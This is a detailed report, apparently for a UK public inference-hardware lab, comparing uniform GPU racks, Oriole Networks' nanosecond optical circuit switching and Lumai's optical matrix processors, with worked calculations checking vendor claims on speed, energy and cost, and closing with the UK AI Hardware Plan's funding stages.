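The firms that build the largest AI systems still connect huge numbers of identical chips. One good reason is memory. Activant Capital, an investment firm, describes a Google system that links 1,152 of its TPU 8i accelerators and pools 331.8 terabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up 0.3 per cent of that. Nearly all the rest can hold KV caches, so the system can serve very many users each time it reads the weights. The eight-card pipeline has only 27 per cent of its memory left after loading a much smaller model.

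Activant argues that this lowers the cost per token so much that Cerebras cannot compete when many people use a very large model at once. It still describes computing as heterogeneous, meaning that it uses a mix of chips. Specialised chips can still suit customers who will pay more for very fast answers.

Uniform hardware is also easier to keep busy. In the worked example, the rack of compute chips did badly with long answers but outperformed the mixed rack when answers were short. An operator who cannot predict next year's workload may prefer a chip that is reasonably good at everything. If one of many identical chips fails, any other can take over its work, and the operator needs only one type of spare. In a mixed rack, losing a few decode chips can slow everything down even if all the prefill chips still work.

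Model developers can also tailor a model to one kind of system. The Chinese company DeepSeek designed DeepSeek-V3 around the limits of its cluster of 2,048 identical NVIDIA H800 GPUs. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), of DeepSeek, credit this approach with making training and inference cheaper at large scale. A developer can do the same for a mixed system, but must then design around the limits of each kind of chip, and the resulting model may suit only customers with the same mix.

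These arguments are strongest against racks with a few each of many kinds of chip. They are weaker against a system with two large groups of chips, one for prefill and one for decode, and big companies are already moving toward this design. Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium* describes a service that combines AWS's Trainium chips with Cerebras's hardware, and calls it the first such combination available in production. Cluster 2 therefore has a second commercial baseline besides the uniform GPU rack. If the AWS and Cerebras pairing works well, Callosum has to show that a general scheduler for many kinds of chip is better than a system tuned by its makers for two.

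Some buyers may pay more per token for a choice of suppliers. Achterberg says in AlbionVC's announcement that AI sovereignty is about "never being hostage" to a chip factory. A company that can move its work between chipmakers can bargain over prices and is less exposed to a shortage or an export ban. But it might then depend on Callosum's software instead, so it benefits more if it can also change schedulers. ARIA's preference for open interfaces would help with that. CommonAI could test how easily chips can be swapped by replacing one maker's chip in the finished rack with another's and recording how many days of engineering the change takes.

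## Connecting chips through optical switches

Cluster 3 replaces the network between chips. ARIA lists it as "Nanosecond Optical Circuit Switching". Its partner is Oriole Networks, a London company that grew out of research at University College London (UCL). Oriole's product, PRISM, directs data between chips as light, without the electronic switches that data centres normally use.

Chips that run a model together spend part of their time waiting for each other's data. In tensor parallelism, one late message delays all of them.

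### From packets to circuits

An ordinary network cuts data into packets, each with an address. Between racks, packets usually travel as light in glass fibre, but the switches that direct them are electronic. At each switch, a transceiver converts the light into electrical signals. The switch reads the address and holds the packet in a queue until the right output is free. Another transceiver then converts the packet back into light. A packet may go through three or more switches to cross a large cluster. The conversions use power, and the queues make the delay hard to predict.

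An optical circuit switch leaves the data as light. Ottino, Benjamin and Zervas (2022), in *RAMP*, describe how such a network operates. (Georgios Zervas is now Oriole's chief technology officer.) In outline, the steps are:

1. A chip asks to send data to another chip.
2. A controller finds a path and a time at which both ends are free.
3. The equipment sets up the path. No data can cross in the meantime.
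4. The data crosses without conversion or queueing.
5. The controller gives the path to another pair of chips.

A circuit makes the delivery time predictable, but it joins only one pair of ports at a time, while a packet link can carry data for many destinations almost at once. A network with many small messages therefore has to change its circuits constantly.

### Why switching speed matters

Sending one megabyte at 800 gigabits a second takes 10 microseconds. If the switch needs 10 milliseconds to set up each path, the link carries data for only

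10 ÷ (10 + 10,000) = 0.1 per cent

of the time. With a switch that needs 10 nanoseconds, the share is 99.9 per cent. The result depends just as much on how much data each circuit carries:

| Data sent over each circuit | Time to send | Useful time, 10-millisecond switch | Useful time, 10-nanosecond switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | 0.1 microseconds | 0.001% | 91% |
| 1 megabyte | 10 microseconds | 0.1% | 99.9% |
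| 2.6 gigabytes (the cache of an 8,000-token prompt) | 26 milliseconds | 72% | almost 100% |

Slow switches are therefore reasonable for very large transfers but useless for small ones. Oriole told Gazettabyte, an optical communications news site, that the exchanges in AI inference are often only kilobytes in size.

### How PRISM changes the path

The middle of a PRISM network has no moving parts and no electronics. According to Gazettabyte, each chip has a network card with a pluggable module containing a tunable laser. Fibres lead from the module to a glass router that sends each colour of light to a different output, much as a prism does. To reach a different chip, the module changes the laser's colour, the fibre it uses, or both.

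Gazettabyte reported in 2026 that the module sends data in windows of 100 nanoseconds and can set up a new path in 10 nanoseconds. At 800 gigabits a second, a window holds at most 10 kilobytes, and changing the path for every window wastes about a tenth of the capacity. According to an earlier article on the site, the laser needs 100 nanoseconds to change colour. At that speed, changing the path for every window would waste half the capacity, so an independent measurement of the finished module's switching time would be useful.

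The UCL group has shown that much faster switching is possible. In *SWIFT*, Gerard, Parsonson and colleagues (2020) found that a commercial tunable laser could take 14.7 nanoseconds to settle on a new colour. They used two lasers, so that one could send data while the other retuned. An optical amplifier in front of each laser let light through only when the colour was steady. The complete system switched in under 0.9 nanoseconds. The design supports 122 colours, and they tested 21, including the most difficult. *Ultrafast optical circuit switching for data centers using integrated soliton microcombs* (2020) reports a separate laboratory experiment that generated many colours at once and used similar amplifiers to switch between more than 20 of them in under half a nanosecond.

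### Scheduling and timing

A fast laser is of little use if the controller takes a millisecond to choose where to send the data. In *PULSE*, Benjamin, Gerard and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier UCL design that uses dedicated hardware for this job. Each scheduler handles 64 computers, which send their requests in advance. Every 2.3 nanoseconds, it picks a set of requests that do not conflict and assigns them colours and time slots. It can do this 49 times while the previous 120-nanosecond batch of data is crossing the network, and any request that fails goes into a later batch. In the researchers' evaluation, the scheduler used up to 93 per cent of the network's capacity, but the average delay was 0.7 to 1.2 microseconds, far longer than the switching itself.

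RAMP avoids most of this work when the pattern of communication is known in advance, as it usually is in training. Every computer can then calculate from its own position which colour, fibre and time slot to use. Inference is less predictable, especially with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to different groups of weights on different chips. For such traffic, PRISM needs controller cards that receive requests and grant circuits, according to Oriole Networks' white paper *PRISM* (2025). The speed of these cards may matter as much as that of the laser.

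The receiver also has to work out exactly when each bit begins, normally again for each new sender. Commercial receivers typically take microseconds to do this, which would cancel the benefit of a nanosecond switch. In *Synchronous subnanosecond clock and data recovery*, Clark, Cletheroe and colleagues (2020) gave all the computers a common clock and stored the small timing correction for each pair of computers. The network updates these corrections regularly because temperature changes the fibre's length and optical properties. Over two kilometres, a change of one degree shifts the signal by about 80 trillionths of a second, or two bits at the speed they tested.

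With this method, receivers locked on in under 0.625 nanoseconds and the prototype ran for 48 hours without an error. The prototype had only three nodes and ran at 25.6 gigabits a second. Zervas was one of the researchers, but Oriole has not disclosed how PRISM keeps its modules synchronised. PRISM's links are much faster, which probably leaves less room for timing errors.

### Signal loss and failures

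An electronic switch sends out a fresh signal, but in an optical network the same light travels the whole way and must still be strong enough to detect when it arrives. The PULSE design uses a device that splits light equally among all its outputs. With 64 outputs, each receives less than 2 per cent of the light, so amplifiers have to boost the signal. They also add noise, which limits how many outputs the design can have. PRISM's glass router should waste less light because it sends each colour to one output, and a signal passes through it only once.

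*Enabling Reconfiguration-Communication Overlap for Collective Communication in Optical Networks* (2025) notes that optical devices able to switch in nanoseconds or microseconds usually have few ports or lose a lot of light. Oriole's combination of colours and fibres is a way round this limit, but the company does not appear to have published how much light is lost over a complete path.

In its white paper, Oriole promises backup controllers and several paths between every pair of chips, so that no single fault stops the network. If a transceiver breaks in RAMP, every computer stays reachable at slightly lower capacity. A glass router is also unlikely to break down, since it has no electronics. But a failed network card would still cut off its own chip, and losing a chip that holds part of a model can stop all the others. CommonAI could unplug a fibre, a module and a controller in turn and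 record how long the model takes to recover.

### A data centre as one accelerator

In its first description of the project, ARIA envisaged an architecture in which the entire data centre works as "a single, tightly coupled accelerator". At present, software has to account for which chips are close together. A GPU in NVIDIA's latest rack can send 1.6 terabits a second to other racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. It can send nine times as much within its own rack. If all the chips could reach each other equally quickly, an operator could spread a model over any free chips in the building.

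PRISM does not have enough bandwidth for that yet. Its card carries 800 gigabits a second, half as much as NVIDIA's connection between racks and an eighteenth as much as the one inside a rack. The accelerator in the first chatbot example reads its own memory 35 times as fast as it could receive data through the card. PRISM could make a group of racks work together better, but a model that relied on the fastest links inside a rack would slow down if it had to use PRISM for everything.

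Oriole Networks has announced a successor, PRISM Ultra, with 51.2 terabits a second per chip and a delay of 180 nanoseconds between chips. It would link about 1,000 chips directly and up to a million with one intermediate stop. That would be much closer to ARIA's description, but Oriole has not given a release date. Distance also sets a minimum delay, because light takes about five nanoseconds to travel a metre in fibre. A signal between chips 100 metres apart would take about half a microsecond even if the switch added no delay.

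### Optical switches already in use

Google has used mechanical optical circuit switches for years, but they are much slower. Such switches typically take roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds to change a path. *Mission Apollo* (2022) describes Google's Palomar switch, in which two arrays of tiny gold-coated mirrors tilt to steer light from one fibre to another. Cameras monitor the alignment, and a control system adjusts the mirrors to lose as little light as possible. The high-voltage electronics that move the mirrors are among the main reliability problems.

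This is fast enough for Google because it does not change the paths for every message. ServeTheHome reports that the switches can join 9,600 of Google's TPU 8t chips, divide them into groups of any size and replace a failed chip with a spare. Google also uses the switches in the TPU 8i, its chip for inference. Copper cables connect these chips in groups of 32, and optical switches connect the groups. According to Tom's Hardware, data in a system of 1,024 chips now needs at most seven hops, compared with 16 in the older layout. Slow switches can therefore reduce delays in inference if they create a better layout that then stays fixed.

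Optical switches may also be able to move key-value caches between prefill and decode chips. In *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, Yoon and Yu (2026) propose reserving the circuit while prefill is still running. In a typical programming-agent case, prefill took 176 milliseconds, long enough to hide both a 25-millisecond switching delay and the transfer. Their optical network cost 55 to 78 per cent as much as a packet network with half the full capacity in its upper layers, and users waited about as long for the first token as with good packet networks. Each port on the optical switch uses 0.39 watts, compared with 39.4 watts on a packet switch.

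These results come from simulations of up to 256 GPUs, although the researchers measured the prefill times on real ones. They also tried a 10-microsecond switch without reservations, and part of the service became overloaded. For this kind of traffic, good scheduling helped more than a switch 2,500 times as fast. Cluster 3 should therefore include a slow optical switch among its baselines, at least for moving caches.

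NVIDIA is keeping its electronic switches but moving optics closer to them. In co-packaged optics, the parts that convert between electricity and light sit beside the switch chip, which saves power. The switch still reads and queues packets. NVIDIA already uses this design between racks and, according to SemiAnalysis, plans to bring it to the faster network that makes several racks work as one system. As Aggarwal and Chang explain, copper can carry signals only a few metres at these speeds, so larger groups of chips need some form of optical link.

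AMD is supplying the processors for Oriole's cluster, but its venture arm has invested in Salience Labs, another developer of optical switches. Stanciuc (2026), in *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California*, reports that Intel's venture arm and the British Business Bank also invested. Oriole had raised $35 million by the spring of 2026.

### Measurements, simulations and claims

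The UCL experiments on lasers and timing tested individual parts of a network without running an AI model. Two other projects connected real GPUs. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) reports that direct optical links among 32 GPUs cut the delay for small messages by about 13 per cent compared with a design based on NVIDIA's switches. The links were fixed, and the researchers rearranged them by hand. *Opus* (2026) used a real mechanical switch to connect eight GPUs for training. The light returned to normal within 200 milliseconds of a command to change the path. Its tests with up to 64 GPUs only emulated the optical switch, and those with up to 2,048 were simulations.

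RAMP's gains are much larger, but they come from simulations and cost estimates for training. The design completed common exchanges between computers 7.6 to 171 times as fast as its competitors and used 38 to 47 times less energy than a packet network of the same capacity. That packet network would be impractical, because it would need more than 300 megawatts for 65,536 computers. RAMP would use 7 to 8 megawatts, more than the roughly 5 megawatts of a realistic packet network with a sixty-fourth of the capacity between servers.

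Oriole Networks' *Oriole to Deploy World’s First AI System with Pure Photonic Network* (2026) claims that PRISM cuts power use in the network core by 81 per cent and GPU idle time from 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The first figure comes from a comparison with a reference design for 32,000 nodes. The second may not apply to inference. It resembles the white paper's claim that network delays can take up 40 to 60 per cent of training time. The Next Web's *A UK startup says it can cut data centre network power* points out that nobody has independently tested either claim at production scale.

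Even if the idle time fell from 60 to 1 per cent, the same GPUs would do only about two and a half times as much work. The Next Web reports that Oriole expects roughly a tenfold increase in inference output, so the rest would have to come from something else, such as larger batches. The power saving matters less. If the network core used 5 per cent of a cluster's electricity, cutting that by 81 per cent would take 4 per cent off the electricity bill. Electricity was only a quarter of the cost per token in the earlier worked example, so tokens would be about 1 per cent cheaper.

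Oriole's chief executive, James Regan, told Fierce Network that Broadcom's fastest switch has a delay of 250 nanoseconds and that Oriole's equivalent would be 10. This comparison is probably too generous to Oriole, because the 250 is the time a packet takes to cross the switch, while the 10 appears to be the time PRISM takes to set up a path. The data may still have to wait for permission to send and for the next window. The lab should measure the whole delay, from the moment one chip has data ready to the moment another can use it.

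By the spring of 2026 PRISM was running in test environments, and Oriole planned to make it available from 2027. The company does not appear to have published measurements of a complete AI model running on it.

### Which workloads would gain

Large mixture-of-experts models that have to answer quickly should gain the most. If layers are the same size as in the earlier pipeline example, sending one token to an expert on another chip means transferring 16 kilobytes, which takes two of PRISM's windows. The destinations change from token to token and from layer to layer, so a switch that takes milliseconds to change connections would be too slow. Oriole's main competitor here is a well-run packet network. Oriole's white paper acknowledges that DeepSeek has dealt with congestion in such networks through complex pipelining, which lets chips work on one batch while they exchange data for another.

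Tensor parallelism gains more from optical switching when the chips are already fast. The 70-billion-weight model needs 160 exchanges per token. If each exchange crossed three packet switches, with a delay of 250 nanoseconds at each, that would add 0.12 milliseconds per token. Removing the delay would save 0.6 per cent of the time in a service that takes 20 milliseconds per token, and 12 per cent in one that takes 1 millisecond. The gain could be larger on congested packet networks, which have longer delays.

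Optical switches don't help a model that fits on one chip. They add little to pipeline parallelism, because its few hand-offs always go to the same neighbour and a fixed cable would do. They also add little to overnight document processing if the operator can use large batches to keep the chips busy while data is in transit.

PRISM's advantage over electronic switches also depends on the size of the cluster. For 8,000 GPUs, PRISM would replace 192 electronic switches and remove 60 per cent of the optical transceivers, according to Gazettabyte. But one of Broadcom's latest switches can handle 102.4 terabits a second, enough to connect 128 chips at 800 gigabits each. If Cluster 3 has no more than 128 chips, PRISM will be competing with a single switch. A poor result there wouldn't rule out PRISM being worth buying for a much larger system.

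## Computing with light

Cluster 3 uses light to carry data between chips, and Cluster 4 uses it to do the arithmetic. Cluster 4's partner is Lumai, which grew out of optics research at the University of Oxford in 2021. ARIA will install Lumai's Iris servers as the lab's first optical processors, according to an announcement in Photonics Online, *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* (3 November 2026). David Lewis, ARIA's chief science and technology officer, called Lumai's technology "the most mature optical compute platform we evaluated".

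Lumai launched its first server, Iris Nova, in April. Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026) describes the server as the first optical computer to run language models with billions of weights in real time. It runs versions of Meta's Llama with 8 and 70 billion weights. Lumai recommends using it mainly for prefill and using conventional chips for decode.

### How light multiplies

In each layer of a model, the computer multiplies a list of input numbers (a vector) by a table of weights (a matrix). For each output, it multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products. Phil Burr, Lumai's head of product, writes in *The Matrix Math That's Breaking Your Inference Stack* (2026) that these operations make up well over 90 per cent of the arithmetic in inference.

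Suppose the inputs are 0.6 and 0.4, and the weights for the first output are 0.5 and 0.25. The simplest kind of optical processor works like this:

1. Converters turn the two numbers into voltages, which set one beam of light to 60 per cent of full brightness and another to 40 per cent.
2. Lenses spread each beam along its own row of a panel. Each spot on the panel holds one weight and lets through that fraction of the light. In the first column, half of the first beam gets through (30) and a quarter of the second (10).
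3. Another lens gathers the light from each column onto a detector. The first detector receives 30 + 10 = 40 per cent.
4. A converter turns the detector's signal back into a number, 0.4.

All the columns do this at once, so a panel with 1,000 columns produces 1,000 outputs in the time it takes to produce one.

Brightness can't be negative, but about half of a model's weights are. One solution is to put the positive and negative weights in separate columns and subtract one detector's reading from the other's. Another is to add a constant to every weight and subtract its effect afterwards, which uses up some of the available brightness range.

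The light wave itself can also carry the sign. A negative number becomes a wave shifted by half a wavelength, so it cancels a positive one where they meet. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues, 2026) uses signed waves in its design for an optical accelerator. Two of the researchers, Jakub Pietrak and James Spall, work at Lumai. According to the company's announcement, Iris encodes numbers in brightness, but Lumai does not appear to have explained how Iris handles the sign.

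### Where the energy goes

The light passes through the lenses and the panel almost for free. Most of the energy goes on converting numbers into light and back. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix needs a million multiply-and-adds, but only 1,000 conversions on the way in and 1,000 on the way out, or 500 operations per conversion. For a matrix with n rows and n columns, the ratio is

n² ÷ 2n = n ÷ 2,

so doubling the width of the matrix doubles the work done for each conversion.

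Whether this beats a GPU depends on how much energy each conversion uses, and estimates differ widely. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) assumes 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each input or output, including the laser. Bagchi and colleagues are far more optimistic about their design. For each token already in the conversation, each layer of their largest model needs about 295,000 conversions and uses 3.31 microjoules, which is 11 picojoules per conversion even with memory and digital arithmetic included.

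For comparison, NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPU performs up to 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and draws 1,400 watts, or about 0.56 picojoules per multiply-and-add. The table uses these three figures. A nanojoule (nJ) is 1,000 picojoules (pJ).

| Matrix | Operations per conversion | Optical, 100 pJ per conversion | Optical, 11 pJ per conversion | GPU at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 50 | 20 nJ | 2.2 nJ | 5.6 nJ |
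| 1,000 × 1,000 | 500 | 200 nJ | 22 nJ | 560 nJ |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 1,024 | 410 nJ | 45 nJ | 2,350 nJ |

For the largest matrix, optics use about a sixth of the GPU's energy on the more cautious assumption and about a fiftieth on the other. For the smallest, optics use more energy than the GPU on the more cautious assumption. Real GPUs rarely reach their peak speed, which improves the comparison for optics, but an optical processor can also sit idle.

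Bagchi and colleagues calculated that converters and the amplifiers behind the detectors would use 67 per cent of the energy in their design, and the laser 2.7 per cent. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a much smaller laboratory system, where the laser delivers 0.03 watts of light, the chip of tiny mirrors that shapes it draws up to 3.8 watts, and the camera that reads the result draws 10 watts. Better converters could therefore save much more energy than better lasers would.

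### Noise and precision

A digital chip gets exactly the same answer every time, but an optical chip measures brightness, and every measurement contains some noise. Even with a perfect detector, a count of N photons has an uncertainty of about √N. Distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number therefore requires roughly 256², or 65,000, photons at full brightness, and every extra bit of precision requires four times as much light.

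Larger matrices save conversions but spread each beam over more weights. Faster operation leaves less time to collect light for each number. A stronger laser can compensate for both, but it uses more energy.

The output converter causes a separate problem. The sum of 2,048 products of 8-bit numbers can be 27 bits long. A GPU keeps the whole sum during the calculation, whereas an 8-bit converter has to round it to one of 256 levels. Many models work well with 8-bit weights and inputs, but they may not tolerate having their sums rounded as well, in layer after layer.

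Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* lists precision "equivalent" to 4-bit and 8-bit integers. The company also says it adapts its rounding to the hardware. It does not appear to have published accuracy scores comparing Llama on Iris with the same model on a GPU. CommonAI could make that comparison before it measures speed, much as MLPerf requires a minimum accuracy.

### Loading the weights

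*Why Disaggregated Inference Needs Two Different Solutions* (Spall, 2026) argues that prefill suits optics because the weights do not change between requests. Each layer has its own weights, however, and no panel can hold a whole model. A 2,048 × 2,048 panel holds about 4.2 million weights, so a model with 70 billion weights would fill it nearly 17,000 times.

Changing the weights is slow in the design by Bagchi and colleagues because tiny mirrors have to move and settle. New inputs can then pass through at 8 billion a second. Lumai's page gives a target of one exaOPS, or a billion billion operations a second, within 10 kW. That would take about 15 such panels.

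Lumai has not disclosed how Iris stores its weights or how quickly it changes them, so the figures here are based on an assumed loading time of 50 microseconds per panel. Loading the 70-billion-weight model through 15 panels would then take more than 1,100 rounds, or 0.056 seconds, while the arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt takes only 0.00014 seconds. The server would still finish before the GPU in the first chatbot example, which took 0.14 seconds, but it would spend only about 0.25 per cent of its running time calculating. It would need a batch of 400,000 tokens to spend as long calculating as loading.

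Bagchi and colleagues give each panel two sets of mirrors, so one set can load while the other works. This hides the loading delay if the batch is big enough. Four or five prompts of 88,000 tokens would be enough, as would 400 prompts of 1,000 tokens, though few users would wait for a server to collect 400 requests.

Mixture-of-experts models make this harder. If a model sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, each expert receives one token in 32, and the batch has to be 32 times as large to keep the optics equally busy. Spall acknowledges this and says the case for optics still holds if the experts are large and there are enough simultaneous requests.

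### Memory and the work that stays electronic

Light beams pass through one another without interacting, which is useful for adding them up but makes it hard to build optical circuits for functions such as replacing every negative number with zero. Burr explains in *Photonics*, a guest article for Computer Weekly, that ordinary processors still handle such functions, along with memory and control.

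This electronic work limits the gain. Even if the optical part took no time, Lumai could make all of prefill 50 times as fast only by leaving no more than 2 per cent of the original running time on electronics.

Attention, the comparison of each token with earlier ones, may be the largest obstacle. It multiplies two sets of numbers that both depend on the prompt, so there are no fixed weights to load once and reuse. In the 70-billion-weight model from the pipeline example, attention makes up about 1 per cent of the arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt and about 45 per cent for an 88,000-token prompt. Long prompts make prefill demanding enough to need special hardware, but they also increase the share of work that suits optics least. Bagchi and colleagues compute attention digitally. Lumai does not appear to have said how Iris does it.

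The key-value cache also has to reach the decode chip. In the earlier example of mixed chips, prefill took 0.56 seconds and sending the cache took 0.05 seconds. If prefill were 50 times as fast, it would take 0.011 seconds, and sending the cache over the network would become the slower step.

### What Lumai claims

Lumai has made several claims about Iris, but none of the published versions names a GPU.

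| Claim | Compared with | How Lumai presents it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% less power | Conventional GPU designs | A potential saving |
| 50 times the speed | "Transistor-only accelerators" | The top of a roadmap that starts at 4 times |
| One-tenth the total cost of ownership | Conventional GPU designs | A saving that Iris "could" achieve |
| At least 16 times the energy efficiency per inference, with silicon for decode | "Silicon-only systems" | A present ability |
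| About 10 times as much computing per watt in prefill | "GPU-based equivalents" | A result of Lumai's tests on Iris Nova |

Lumai's *The future of AI acceleration* includes the roadmap, but the headline of the November announcement has "50x higher processing speeds" with no mention of it. *Lumai Lands Funds to Push 3D Optical Computing*, in Optics & Photonics News, reported the figures of 50 times and 90 per cent in April 2025, a year before Iris Nova came out.

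The comparison does not specify a GPU, and the choice matters a great deal. Patel and colleagues measured up to 55 times as much performance from NVIDIA's GB200 rack as from its older H100. Hardware that is 50 times as fast as one GPU may therefore be no faster than another.

The tenfold figure is the best supported, because it comes from a test of an existing machine and applies to a specific phase. Lumai's *The Next AI Infrastructure Challenge Is Before the First Token* (2026) reports it but omits the model size, prompt length, batch size and precision. The figure is at least plausible, since on a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix a tenth of the Blackwell Ultra's energy would be about 57 picojoules per conversion, which is between the two estimates above. But Lumai gives that matrix size for its next two models, Iris Aura and Iris Tetra, and Iris Nova's may be smaller.

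### How much a better prefill can save

If prefill uses a share f of the energy for a request, and optics reduce that part to nothing, the whole request becomes more efficient by at most

1 ÷ (1 − f).

A share of 60 per cent therefore limits the gain to 2.5 times. A gain of 16 times needs a share of about 94 per cent, unless decode becomes more efficient too.

The "compute chip" from the earlier mixed-hardware example gives a rough idea of f for different jobs. It took 0.56 seconds to process an 8,000-token prompt and 3.5 milliseconds for each token of the answer, with 16 users sharing the chip during decode. The table uses time as a proxy for energy, which probably understates prefill's share slightly because a chip usually draws less power while it waits for memory.

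| Task with an 8,000-token prompt | Answer | Prefill's share | Gain if prefill were free | Gain if prefill were 10 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a summary | 500 tokens | 24% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Extract a few facts | 50 tokens | 76% | 4.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Choose a category | 5 tokens | 97% | 33 times | 7.9 times |

A 16-fold gain is possible only when answers are about ten tokens or fewer. Sorting documents, filtering harmful messages and ranking search results can work with answers that short, but ordinary chatbots give much longer ones.

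Lumai's *Why AI Inference Hardware Must Specialize* (2026) argues that long prompts are now normal and make prefill the largest cost. A typical AgentX request from a programming agent has 88,000 input tokens, which seems to support this, but the cache may already hold most of them. GMI Cloud's *Reduce LLM Inference Latency* notes that a service can also skip prefill for instructions that many users' prompts share, by reusing that common beginning. If an agent adds only a few hundred new tokens to a long conversation, there is little prefill left to speed up. Attention would make up more than 60 per cent of the arithmetic for those tokens, because it compares each one with the whole conversation.

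### Sixteen times

Lumai's two efficiency figures are hard to reconcile. If optics make prefill 10 times as efficient, they cannot make the whole request 16 times as efficient, even when prefill uses all the energy. The whole request could reach that figure only if the silicon chips that handle decode improved by more than 16 times, a larger gain than the optics provide.

The figure of 16 may refer to a later Iris server. Lumai's target for Aura and Tetra is 100 trillion operations a second per watt, about 28 times the Blackwell Ultra's peak. Even if prefill became 28 times as efficient and decode stayed the same, a 16-fold overall gain would require prefill to have used 97 per cent of the energy originally.

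Decode chips are improving. SiliconANGLE's *Netflix co-founder backs $312M round for optical inference appliance maker Olix* (2026) describes two that keep data in fast memory on the chip, NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX and the DX-1 that the London company Olix is developing. Suppose prefill originally used 60 per cent of a request's energy, such a chip cut decode energy fivefold, and Iris cut prefill energy tenfold. The request would become about 7 times as energy-efficient. But a buyer who used the same decode chip with a GPU for prefill would already get about 1.5 times the original efficiency, so Iris would account for the remaining factor of nearly 5.

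Optics might also help with decode directly. Bagchi and colleagues propose storing one list of numbers per token instead of separate keys and values, and using light to recalculate both whenever the model needs them. This halves the memory traffic for the cache. In their simulations, attention runs almost twice as fast with long conversations, and a whole layer runs 1.18 times as fast as on the ideal GPU. They estimate that attention would use 37 to 43 per cent less energy than they measured on real GPUs. However, the method suits models in which every attention head has its own keys and values. Llama 3, which Iris Nova runs, shares them among heads, so the method would save less.

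### Power and total cost

The claim of 90 per cent less power needs the same correction. If prefill used 60 per cent of the energy and optics cut that part by 90 per cent, the total would fall by 54 per cent. That would still be a large saving for a data centre that cannot get a bigger grid connection.

The claim of one-tenth the total cost is much harder to meet. The £3 million commercial rack in the worked example cost £114 an hour, of which £86 was for equipment. Even with 90 per cent less electricity, a replacement with the same output would have to cost less than about £300,000 to bring the total down to a tenth. That price would have to include the decode chips, which Lumai does not make.

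Lumai argues that its parts are cheap because they resemble ones that data centres already buy in large numbers for communications. That may be right, but the company does not appear to have published a price for any Iris server. Installation should be inexpensive because the servers need only air cooling, and the 10 kW in Lumai's target is well below the 40 kW per rack that Kao Data can cool with air.

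### What other optical processors have achieved

Lumai's demonstration is unusual for its scale. *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (2025) notes that most experiments with optical AI have used small image classifiers, and that only a handful of papers analyse large language models. For example, the chip described in the University of Florida's *New light-based chip boosts power efficiency of AI tasks 100 fold* recognised handwritten digits with about 98 per cent accuracy. That task needs only a tiny model, and conventional chips do it equally well.

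*Nature* published a more ambitious result in April 2025. A processor from the American company Lightmatter ran ResNet, an image classifier, and BERT, an early language model, with nearly the accuracy of electronic chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 3.6 trillion for the Blackwell Ultra's less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The result demonstrated the processor's precision well but did not show an energy saving over current GPUs.

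*LightMat-HP* (2026) shows how matrix size affects an optical system's energy efficiency. The system performed 1.23 billion operations per joule on a 16 × 16 matrix and 39.14 billion on a 1,024 × 1,024 one, where its fixed overhead mattered less. NVIDIA's RTX 3060, a gaming card from 2021, reached 39.41 billion. Most of the optical system's overhead came from its converters and digital circuits.

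### The case against optical computing

Sceptics can point to a survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), which observes that companies pursuing optical computing have found their nearest market in communication. The clearest case is Lightmatter, which commits itself to connecting chips instead in the foreword to *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), its own account of the processor. The survey also cites research that found optics save energy mainly with large models and large batches.

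Lumai's best reply is that its hardware differs from Lightmatter's. Lightmatter guides light through channels on a chip. In many such designs, as Bagchi and colleagues explain, a wider matrix sends the light through more components in a row, which increases losses and errors. Lumai sends its beams through open space, where a wider matrix does not add components to the light's path. Lumai's *The Power Of Optical Compute* claims that computing power therefore grows with the square of the matrix's width, while electrical power grows only in proportion to the width. The table of energy used in conversion supports this as long as converters use most of the energy and the matrix is full. The physics is sound, but the limits on decode, attention and loading weights remain.

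Silicon chips will also compete for the same work. NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a chip designed for prefill, in September 2025 (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025, *Another Giant Leap*). The chip prioritises arithmetic over memory speed. Nearly a year later, Burr (2026) wrote in *Prefill Is the Bottleneck Nobody's Solving* that no purpose-built prefill processor was in commercial use. If one goes on sale, it will be a better baseline for Iris than a general-purpose GPU.

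CommonAI could separate these effects by running the same model on three systems: GPUs for both phases, GPUs for prefill with a specialised chip for decode, and Iris for prefill with the same decode chip. The difference between the last two would be Lumai's contribution. The test should include short and long prompts, with and without a stored cache, and measure the electricity used by every server.

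## How a tested technology could reach government and commercial buyers

An operator who orders 100 racks at £3 million each, the price in the worked example, spends £300 million. Before buying from a start-up, that operator will want to see a complete rack do real work for months. But the start-up usually needs an order before it can afford to build one. Oriole, for example, had raised $35 million (about £27 million) by the spring of 2026. Buying one commercial rack to compare with its own system would take a ninth of that, and Oriole would still have to build its system and pay people to run both.

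The lab covers much of this cost, but it does not provide a customer, which even a well-funded company may lack. Fractile, a British chip company, raised £165 million in May 2026 and could pay for several racks itself. But buyers would still trust a working installation at someone else's site more than a test Fractile had run. The UK government's AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 offers help with both the cost and finding a customer.

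### The AI Hardware Plan

The plan divides a company's progress into four stages, which the government calls develop, demonstrate, deploy and scale. The table lists the main offers to hardware companies, including money that ministers added in December.

| Stage | Support | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Grants and help with prototypes | Up to £100 million |
| Demonstrate | Scaling Inference Lab | £25 million, besides ARIA's £50 million |
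| Demonstrate | AIRR Foundry at Durham University | £9.8 million |
| Deploy | Advance Market Commitment | £150 million |
| Deploy | Later purchase of specialised chips | £250 million |
| Scale | Venture fund led by the American investor Playground Global | Up to £150 million |
| Scale | Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million, not only for hardware |

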